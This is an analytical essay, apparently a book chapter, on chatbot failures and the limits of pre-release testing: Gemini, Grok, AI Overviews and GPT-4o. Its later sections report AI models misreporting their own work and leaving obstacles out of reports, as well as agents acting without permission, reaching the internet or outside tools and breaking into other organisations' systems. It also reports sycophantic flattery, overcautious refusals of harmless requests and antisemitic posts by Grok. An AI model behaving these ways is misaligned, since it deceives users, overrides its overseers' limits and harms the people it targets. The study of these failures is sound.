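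But Microsoft seems to have also tried GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which found that Microsoft had tested the model there through Bing in 2022, although OpenAI had advised against it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that this happened before its Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Microsoft describes the board as a joint body, whose process for reviewing models before release dates from 2021. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but said the companies needed to get used to following their own safety procedures.

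Neither report identifies the model that answered Gupta. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had received a public complaint about the model behind the new Bing well before the launch. Microsoft could settle this by publishing which model it was running in India on 23 November 2022.

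## Instructions and corrections that misfire: Gemini and Grok

Microsoft's changes to Bing's chatbot were crude, but they did roughly what the company wanted. Other companies' corrections have themselves caused scandals. In 2024 Google tried to make its chatbot Gemini draw a wider range of people, and Gemini changed the ethnicity of historical figures. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler while running on instructions to be frank and engaging.

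### Why a general instruction goes too far

Suppose a school tells a photographer that every picture in its brochure should show boys and girls together. When he photographs the girls' football team, he includes only girls. He knows why the school gave the instruction, so he works out for himself that this picture is an exception.

An AI model can sometimes do the same, because it has learned a lot about what people usually mean. But it may apply the instruction to different requests than the operator would. If the operator made the correction through training, the model may have no written instruction to interpret, only a greater tendency to produce mixed groups whatever the request.

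The operator can write exceptions into the instruction, but somebody has to think of them first. It can also explain the instruction's purpose and leave the rest to the model, which helps only if the model judges well. People who write a correction usually have one fault in mind and check whether that fault is gone, so anyone who checked only the classroom photos would think the school's instruction had worked.

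### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had a good reason to correct its image generator. Algérie360's *« Je suis seule avec un Italien » vs « avec un Algérien »* describes a 2023 test in which the news agency Bloomberg asked another generator, Stable Diffusion, for pictures of people in various jobs. Almost all the people in powerful positions were white men.

Gemini began to make pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using a Google model called Imagen 2. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account of what followed. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, Raghavan wrote, because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

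The tuning also affected pictures of the past. The most notorious showed Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Gemini refused other requests, and users complained that these included requests for pictures of white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

Raghavan gave two causes. First, the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Second, the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

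The first cause was that the correction lacked necessary exceptions. Raghavan later said that Gemini should follow requests that name a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and should depict particular cultures and periods accurately. A program can detect the word "white" fairly easily, but "a German soldier in 1943" mentions no ethnicity, so recognising that exception requires some knowledge of history. Gemini could presumably have explained in writing who served in the German army, but its tuning did not make it use that knowledge when it generated images.

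This kind of error is much easier to find than the one in Google Photos. Google has not explained exactly how the tuning worked, but suppose it gave each person in a picture an equal chance of belonging to any of four ethnic groups. A request for four German soldiers of 1943 would produce four white men only once in 256 attempts. The mistake would be rare among all requests, because few people ask for such soldiers, but almost everybody who did ask would see it. A single test with a historical request would probably have revealed it.

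The second cause is harder to assess. A finished model doesn't become more cautious by itself, so somebody at Google must have changed the model or the rules around it, before or after the launch. Raghavan did not say what changed, but he wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Such tuning can also make a model refuse requests that only resemble the forbidden ones, but whether it did so here is unknown.

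Raghavan also reminded readers that all such models "hallucinate", meaning that they sometimes get things wrong. But that is a poor explanation for these pictures, because nobody at the company encourages an ordinary hallucination, and Google had deliberately pushed the pictures in this direction.

Gemini clearly did not do what Google intended, but the case also shows that Google had considerable control over the pictures. Its tuning changed them a great deal, though it could not confine the change to the requests it had in mind. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google switched the feature back on, but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

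### Alone with a Briton, alone with an Indian

In August 2026 Google had to explain another set of answers that depended on ethnicity, this time from AI Overviews, its search summaries. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, followed up a complaint on Reddit by searching for "I'm alone with an African". The advice in the summary was to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. For people alone with a Briton, the suggestion was a cup of tea.

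Others found similar contrasts. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that a French comedian was told about charm and animated conversation when she named an Italian, but was asked whether she felt in danger when she named an Algerian. According to NDTV's *'Call Police If You're Alone With An Indian Man?'*, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle got warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men, but mostly casual answers about women of various nationalities.

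*Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Google told Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's publication, that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. A frightened person may type only a few words, and "I'm alone with my ex-husband" could be a call for help. If Google's explanation is right, a measure that makes sense in the cases its designers had in mind reached beyond them, as with Gemini's pictures, and affected people who were in no danger.

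But the explanation is incomplete, because the search about the Briton also contained the word "alone". The flag may explain why Google's summaries gave emergency advice to people who had not asked for it, but not why the advice depended on who was in the room.

Google also said that results varied widely between searches and that the warnings were not unique to any one group, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. Some evidence supports this. Drecksler notes that the warning still appeared for a person from Virginia Beach after the nationality searches had become neutral, and that a search about a Haitian produced a sensible reply that origin made no difference. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026), a search researcher in Montreal got a warning about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu, though Mitra notes that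 other users had reported warnings about other religions. Results probably vary with the place, the time and the user, and Google may also choose at random among several possible answers.

Random variation can look like prejudice. Suppose a warning appeared in 40% of searches, whichever nationality the user named. Someone who tried one search for a Briton and one for an Indian would get a warning only for the Indian 24% of the time, and would be far more likely to post that result than two identical ones. But a warning only for the Briton would be just as common, and somebody would surely have posted that too. Nearly all the published tests show a difference in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

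The French technology site Next tried similar prompts on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones, and that all three described Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude did so only after Next rephrased the statement as a direct question. The models may have picked up these prejudices from their training text, but Google has not said whether this happened in AI Overviews. It could find out by repeating each search a few hundred times from one place, with and without the word "alone", and comparing the nationalities.

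Google seems to have tried several remedies. By 26 August the summaries contained a request for more context or a general reply. For some searches in French, Google stopped showing a summary. Asking for context is probably the best of these remedies, because a frightened person can still get help without anyone being called dangerous.

AI Overviews had misread short searches before. *Google AI Overviews glitch misreads search queries as commands* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that in May 2026 people who looked up the word "disregard" got the reply "Understood. Message disregarded" above a large blank space. They wanted a definition, but the summary treated the word as an order.

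### Baseball and "white genocide"

Google changed Gemini's pictures by tuning the model. At xAI, the trouble in 2025 came mostly from the system prompt, which employees could edit much more easily. Grok replies publicly when X users tag it in a post. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes four incidents in six months.

In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out.

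In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide. When one user tried to check a report about a pitcher's pay, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball. On 15 May xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

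If whoever made the change wanted Grok to promote the claim, it only partly worked. Grok told the baseball fan that the claim was "highly debated", but added that South African courts had called it imagined. The change affected which topic Grok raised more reliably than what Grok said about it. It is unclear why the topic came up in unrelated conversations. The instruction may not have been limited to questions about South Africa, or Grok may have failed to apply the limit. The exact wording would settle this, but xAI's statement only described the instruction.

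In the same week, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification for this too, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

These incidents show why the system prompt is a powerful but risky form of control. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds. An employee can therefore alter thousands of public replies in a few minutes. Whoever wrote the text in May evidently had this power, and xAI said it had not authorised the change. The company's problem was therefore at least partly one of controlling its own staff.

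### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company updated the published prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It also instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

On 8 July a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok gave that name and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When people asked what this meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames kept appearing in "anti-white" activism. Asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it named Hitler and recommended camps.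 It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in a video game.

Users told Grok that it had the wrong woman and seemed to be relying on far-right troll accounts. CBS News found that Grok admitted the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress from both parties sent to Musk, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

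xAI published its explanation a few days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code "upstream" of the bot, which here seems to mean software that prepares the text before the model reads it. The update accidentally brought back a set of old instructions that xAI had retired. They remained in use for 16 hours.

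The timing is plausible. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. in California is 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. in New York. Czopek reports that at around 6 p.m. Eastern time Grok began calling its earlier posts an unacceptable error and condemning Hitler.

xAI blamed three lines in particular. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post had already said.

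Any company might write most of these instructions for a chatbot on a social network. It makes sense to answer a joke more lightly than a post from a grieving parent. But the instruction to reflect the tone of a post had no exception for posts by neo-Nazis. According to xAI, it caused Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The same tendency to match tone probably made Sydney hostile, but xAI had asked for it in Grok's instructions.

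### Were the instructions or the model to blame?

xAI said that the faulty update was independent of the language model underneath, a phrase quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. On 12 July, the day the apology reached most readers, Musk seemed to disagree. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduces the post, which says that it is surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler. The foundation model is the chatbot without its instructions.

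The two statements don't quite contradict each other. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, and the model may have learned the antisemitism from its training text, which contained plenty of it. Mahadevan notes that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

Three tests on the same conversations would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | If the instructions were enough | If the model was enough | If it took both |
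|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's model with the three lines | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| Grok's model without them | Acceptable | Antisemitic | Acceptable |
| Another company's model with them | Antisemitic | Acceptable | Acceptable |

xAI appears to have run the first two. It said that it had found the guilty lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and see what changes. If the posts stopped when xAI removed the lines, the model was not enough by itself. But xAI would have used its own model throughout, so the experiments could not show that the model made no contribution. That requires the third test, on a model with different training. Outsiders could try it, since the three lines are public, although they would have to reconstruct many of the conversations.

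Until somebody does, the explanation in the last column seems the most likely. Musk had every reason to want a quick fix through the prompt, but he wrote that hours of work had not produced one. But Grok had not praised Hitler on this scale before the update, so the model's training can't be the only cause.

Musk had offered a different explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That fits the question about historical figures, which invited the answer "Hitler", but not the first Steinberg reply. The user had asked who was in a picture, and Grok added the remark about the surname unprompted. Engadget also reports Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

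xAI's account could still cover some of these cases, because Grok may have been imitating other posts in the thread. To find out, somebody would have to read every thread from those 16 hours and check whether a person had posted something antisemitic before Grok did. If Grok often came first, neither compliance nor imitation of the thread would be a sufficient explanation. The number of offensive replies is less useful here. A hundred repetitions of a trope in an hour could come from a hundred users who were all trying to provoke it.

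The largest public collection of Grok's posts can't settle the question. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,098,394 tweets from 182,707 conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. A program that detects offensive language flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. The researchers read these and found that Grok was rarely offensive unprompted. Usually a user had asked it to play a character or had sworn at it first. One user insulted Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok explained the science in equally foul language.

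This is good evidence that Grok copied people's tone, and that it did so over a much longer period than the 16 hours in July. But the program flagged no threats and no attacks on any group's identity in the collection, although Grok had recommended camps for people with Jewish surnames. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst posts before the team could collect them. xAI had good reason to remove such posts quickly, but probably only xAI can now check its explanation against the full set of posts.

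Later tests of Grok don't settle the matter either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok condemned Nazism as strongly as the scale allowed every time, even when the user had said that history judged the Nazis too harshly. GPT, Claude and Google's Gemma did the same. This is reassuring about the newer version of Grok, but the researchers asked directly whether Nazism was evil, and in July 2025 Grok condemned Hitler "unequivocally" within hours of praising him. A test closer to the original failure would place Grok in a thread full of antisemitic jokes and ask it about something else.

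### Grok 4 looks up its own name

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, a day after the posts. People soon noticed that if they asked for its surname, it might answer "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the viral meme about the old version.

Web pages about the first failure had therefore contributed to the next. The old instructions had been removed by then, but the new model treated a search result as a fact about itself, without being provoked. Any chatbot that searches the web can do this, because many pages repeat a famous mistake.

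Something similar happened to Google in August 2026, with a better outcome. After newspapers covered the warnings about nationalities, a French search about being alone with a Moroccan returned an explanation that the phrase came from a viral test of AI bias. Algérie360 attributes this to the press coverage, which AI Overviews was now summarising. In both cases, material about an old failure changed the new answers in a way the operator had not planned.

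When people asked Grok 4 what it thought about a subject, it also searched for what Musk or xAI had said. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it tried to agree with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that no official instruction told it to do this. xAI said it did not want the model to behave this way.

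xAI added lines to the prompt to counter both habits. They told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. For questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, Grok was told not to trust outside sources and to avoid searching. xAI later extended this to cases where the user asks for a search. It called the change a mitigation and said a fix to the underlying model was coming.

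The new rule has the same weakness as the instructions that Google and xAI had to correct earlier. It is meant for people who ask Grok its surname, but somebody who asks what Grok posted on 8 July is also asking about its behaviour. Taken literally, the rule would stop Grok from consulting news reports to answer that question, even though they are far more reliable than the model's memory.

### What did xAI want Grok to be?

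Google obviously did not want Gemini to produce pictures of Black soldiers in Hitler's army. xAI's intent is more disputed, because the company did want Grok to offend some people.

Musk presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. In June 2025 he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", for use in training. The replies Czopek lists include claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. The July prompt, with its line about politically incorrect claims, followed. In their letter, the members of Congress asked whether xAI planned any versions of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

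xAI very probably did not want Grok to praise Hitler. The company stopped Grok's replies, deleted posts and apologised in the same week that it was trying to sell a new model. It said it intended Grok to give helpful and truthful answers. The published prompt, which xAI wrote before the scandal, is better evidence. In it, xAI asked for politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and the claim that Jewish surnames explain political extremism is not well substantiated.

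However, the accident xAI described explains only why retired instructions came back into use. Somebody at xAI had written those instructions, presumably because the company once wanted a chatbot that was not afraid to offend. xAI had also deliberately included the line about politically incorrect claims in the current prompt.

It is uncertain whether that line contributed. It was in force before the 7 July update, and the praise of Hitler came after the update, which supports xAI's version. But TechCrunch had reported on 6 July that Grok was writing about the influence of Jewish executives in Hollywood, so the retired lines can't explain everything that month. xAI also had an interest in blaming text it had already discarded rather than text it had just published.

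The July posts are best described as mostly the result of a careless request, like the shop's order to make every customer happy. xAI asked for a Grok that would offend the right people and talk like everyone else on X, but did not write down the limits clearly enough. Deciding which offensive statements it was willing to publish, and then filtering out the rest, would have helped xAI more than understanding the model better. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account announced that xAI had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which xAI could have done before the launch.

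### The sexualised pictures of early 2026

Grok drew criticism again around the start of 2026, this time for editing photographs. Users of X replied to other people's pictures with requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", and Grok produced the edited images. Chicago Policy Review reports millions of sexualised edits, including some of minors, and treats the case as further evidence that developers can't control their models.

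The case fits that argument badly. Grok interpreted the requests correctly and produced what users asked for, so the main question is why xAI had built a public tool that accepted them. The requests were also predictable, since Google had tuned Gemini two years earlier to avoid sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. An operator that accepts nearly every request has also made a choice, although Gemini's refusals of harmless requests show that caution has drawbacks.

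xAI tried to patch the feature after the backlash. Chicago Policy Review makes a stronger point when it says that Musk still could not reliably stop Grok from undressing people. A filter that blocks "remove her clothes" may well miss the same request in different words. But xAI could have switched off the editing of photographs of people until it had a better safeguard, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024.

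## What testing before release can and cannot show

Microsoft, Google and xAI have said rather little about how they tested the products that embarrassed them. OpenAI has said much more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic: it flattered people or agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also fuelled people's anger and reinforced their negative emotions.

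### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI tested the new version offline on mathematics, coding, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

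Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as a problem. They may well have noticed the flattery without calling it that, since more praise would change a chatbot's tone.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages the behaviour and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

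OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see from users' feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. Many people therefore had the new version for three or four days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Neither account estimates how many of them got bad advice or acted on it.

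### How good changes combined badly

The update combined several changes, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, work on ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them. Each of these had looked beneficial by itself, but the company initially thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

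Two changes to a model's training can each look harmless when tested alone but teach it to flatter users when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks about a plan to spend all their savings on a shop for left-handed scissors. In training, a candid answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one, so the model learns to be candid. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score reduces that lead by 2 points, and so does a second change. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores 1 point more. With both, the flattering answer scores 1 point more, and the model learns to flatter.

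Each change might therefore have passed even a good test for sycophancy on its own. But OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch, so the combination explains what caused the flattery but not why OpenAI released the model with it.

### Using the same ratings to train and to test

OpenAI trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judged the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Similarly, if a school pays tutors according to how much their pupils like them, a survey of the pupils will probably make the scheme look successful, regardless of how much they have learned.

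People also give these ratings too early to know how the advice will turn out. Someone told it is brave to leave a steady job may give a thumbs-up at once, and is unlikely to change it if the plan fails six months later. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A basic test for flattery would not have been expensive. Testers could give the model 200 mediocre essays and ask it to mark each one out of ten twice, once saying that the user wrote it and once saying that a stranger did. If the model gives higher marks when the user is the author, it is flattering the user. This test would miss some kinds of sycophancy, such as encouraging a user's anger, but it would produce a number to weigh against the good A/B test results.

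Overruling the testers was a mistake, though an understandable one. Somebody will dislike almost any new version, and a company that stopped for every objection would release very little. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a week's delay would have made little difference to its users. In that week, it could have asked the testers which conversations had bothered them and turned those conversations into a test.

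### Four limits

Testing can fail to prevent a problem for at least four reasons. A rare failure may not occur during a test. People may use the system in ways the test did not include. The tests may not measure the property that goes wrong. Finally, the company may release the system even though somebody has seen a problem or a warning.

| Case | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's hiring tool | Measurement | Amazon found the bias itself, but apparently had no check that could rule out more |
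| Google Photos | Sampling and coverage | The offensive label was rare, and too few employees had tried the app |
| Tay | Coverage | Microsoft's stress tests missed the attack that hostile users found |
| Lee Luda | Coverage | Scatter Lab had apparently not asked enough plain questions about minorities |
| BlenderBot 3 | Decision | Meta expected offensive answers and released the bot with a warning |
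| Sydney | Coverage and decision | Most test conversations were short, and a user's complaint led nowhere |
| Gemini's pictures | Coverage | Google had apparently tried too few historical requests |
| AI Overviews on nationalities | Measurement | The bias shows only when someone compares the answers for different groups |
| Grok's posts in 2025 | Coverage | Changes to the instructions could undo whatever earlier tests had shown |
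| Grok's edited photographs | Decision | The requests were predictable, and xAI accepted them |
| GPT-4o | Measurement and decision | OpenAI had no release test for flattery and overruled its testers' doubts |

Some of these assignments are guesses, because the companies have not published their tests. Coverage is the most common limit in the table, and sampling appears only once. Rare failures probably get past testing more often than the table shows, because a fault that affects one user in a million seldom becomes a scandal unless it is as offensive as the one in Google Photos. Still, most of these companies would have gained more from different tests than from more of the same ones.

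### What 10,000 conversations without a failure show

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and see no failures. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. If the failure rate were higher, the testers would very probably have seen at least one failure, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to XiaoIce's record.

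If the public then has a million conversations a day with the chatbot, a failure rate at this upper limit would mean 300 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations would pass the smaller test about 90% of the time, then fail about ten times a day in public use.

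As with XiaoIce's record, the upper limit means little if real conversations differ from those in the test. Suppose 1% of real conversations are long and personal, the test included none of these, and the chatbot fails in half of them. A million conversations would then produce 5,000 failures, nearly 17 times the supposed upper limit. The 10,000 test conversations also do not count as 10,000 independent trials if most are slight variations on the same hundred questions.

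Automated tests like the one Microsoft ran on Bing's chatbot can produce millions of conversations cheaply. But if the program that checks them detects only one failure in ten, finding none in 10,000 conversations gives an upper limit of about 3 failures in 1,000, ten times what it would be if the program detected every failure. Strictly speaking, the company also has to start counting again whenever it changes the model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

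This arithmetic would not have helped much with GPT-4o. Its flattery was apparently common enough for OpenAI to notice within days, so testers must have had plenty of chances to see it, but they needed a way to recognise it as a fault.

### What testing has caught

Tests that catch a fault get much less attention than tests that miss one, because a fault that a company fixes before launch seldom makes the news. Amazon discovered the bias in its hiring tool without a public scandal, and Google reportedly fixed a fault that made its Nest camera misidentify Black people before the camera went on sale.

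Recent tests have also affected OpenAI's releases. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations led OpenAI to this view. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

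OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also said it had significantly strengthened its protections. Testing can establish an ability like this more easily than good behaviour, because a few successful break-ins are enough to show that a model can hack, while even thousands of polite conversations don't show that it will always be polite.

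A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

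OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, confirmed the decision in a statement to journalists. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Jain said the model had improved by being less lazy, and that developers have to balance keeping a model within scope against the risk that it gives up too easily when a task gets difficult.

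That balance may explain what went wrong. When a website refuses access, a model that gives up too soon will tell the user, whereas a more persistent one may look for another way in. If training against laziness caused the overreach, OpenAI's correction went too far, much as Google's did with Gemini's pictures. But OpenAI said it still had to investigate the root cause.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that testing can stop a release. Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that went wrong and acted on the results. After GPT-4o, it had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it apparently did so here. However, the press reports don't include the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

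Cancelling was also easier because OpenAI had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that Sol, a smaller related model, came out the day after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes Sol as nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra at coding and professional work, for a fifth of the price. The company was also under pressure because its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' systems. It might decide differently about a model it badly needed to sell.

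Those break-ins show that testing before release can itself harm outsiders. ITPro reports that they happened largely during OpenAI's internal evaluations, not during customers' use. The agents got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and an Australian health statistics site, among others. Cancelling a release does not protect anyone from a model that the company keeps running internally. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra.

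Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model and train them with rewards for the correct behaviour. The next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter's review of OpenAI's test results, quotes the company as finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action, but it is still a fault, and OpenAI released this model.

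Test results can also be wrong. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a health test nineteen days after releasing the model, because it had set up the test wrongly. Recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test does not always predict good behaviour in use.

### Volunteers and gradual releases

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it might introduce an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a new version and comment on it before launch. This would probably help catch flattery, because volunteers who know they are testing a chatbot can write that it has become too flattering, which they can't do with a thumbs-up button. They would also try conversations that staff had not thought of.

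People who sign up to test chatbots are not typical users. Someone who asks ChatGPT at two in the morning whether to leave their husband probably wouldn't volunteer for a trial. Trials are also too small to rule out rare failures. If 10,000 volunteers each held ten conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 30 failures a day at a million conversations a day.

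In a gradual release, the company gives the new version to a small share of the public and waits before giving it to more people. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everybody in two days, but needed about two more days to see that it was bad. If it had limited the update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users until then, about 5 million people would have been exposed. Each stage has to last long enough for the company to notice a problem, and some problems take months to appear.

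A small release is of little use if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had already given the GPT-4o update to a small group in the A/B test, and took their approval as a reason to go ahead. The choice of group also matters. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited that model to businesses so they had time to fix weaknesses in their systems. This was a sensible precaution against hacking, but businesses looking for security holes were unlikely to discover how the model responds to a lonely teenager.

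### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring means watching a system for signs of trouble after its release. It worked fairly well for GPT-4o, because users complained and the staff were paying attention. It works less well when users like a bad answer, such as flattery, because they have no reason to report it.

A company may also detect a problem without stopping it right away. Hindustan Times reports that on 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without permission. The company's monitoring detected this quickly, but the agent still ran for about two and a half hours, long enough for a chatbot to have many conversations.

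Rollback is probably the most useful of these remedies when a company has a sound earlier version. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without first understanding exactly why it had become sycophantic. Microsoft had no earlier version of Tay to restore, so it had to take the bot offline. Old versions can also have faults, as Grok's retired instructions did, so a company should test its fallback before it needs it. Rollback also can't reverse what users have already done on a chatbot's advice, such as sending a resignation letter.

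### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's most important promise after the GPT-4o episode was to treat bad behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch. The promise applied even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. This addresses the decision that went wrong in April 2025. Better tests alone might not have done so, because managers could have overruled those too.

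If the rule lets any tester stop a release by feeling uneasy, managers will soon learn to ignore uneasy testers. A short automatic delay would be more practical, because it would give somebody time to find out what the tester saw and try to reproduce it. Once a test can block a launch, staff also have a strong motive to train the model until it passes, so they should keep some test questions out of training. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge it.

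Even with such a rule, the company judges its own product. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly because of the risk of "self-confirmation", meaning that a company may find what it hopes to find. But outsiders can only judge what they get to test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer also objects that companies do not have to listen to such testers.

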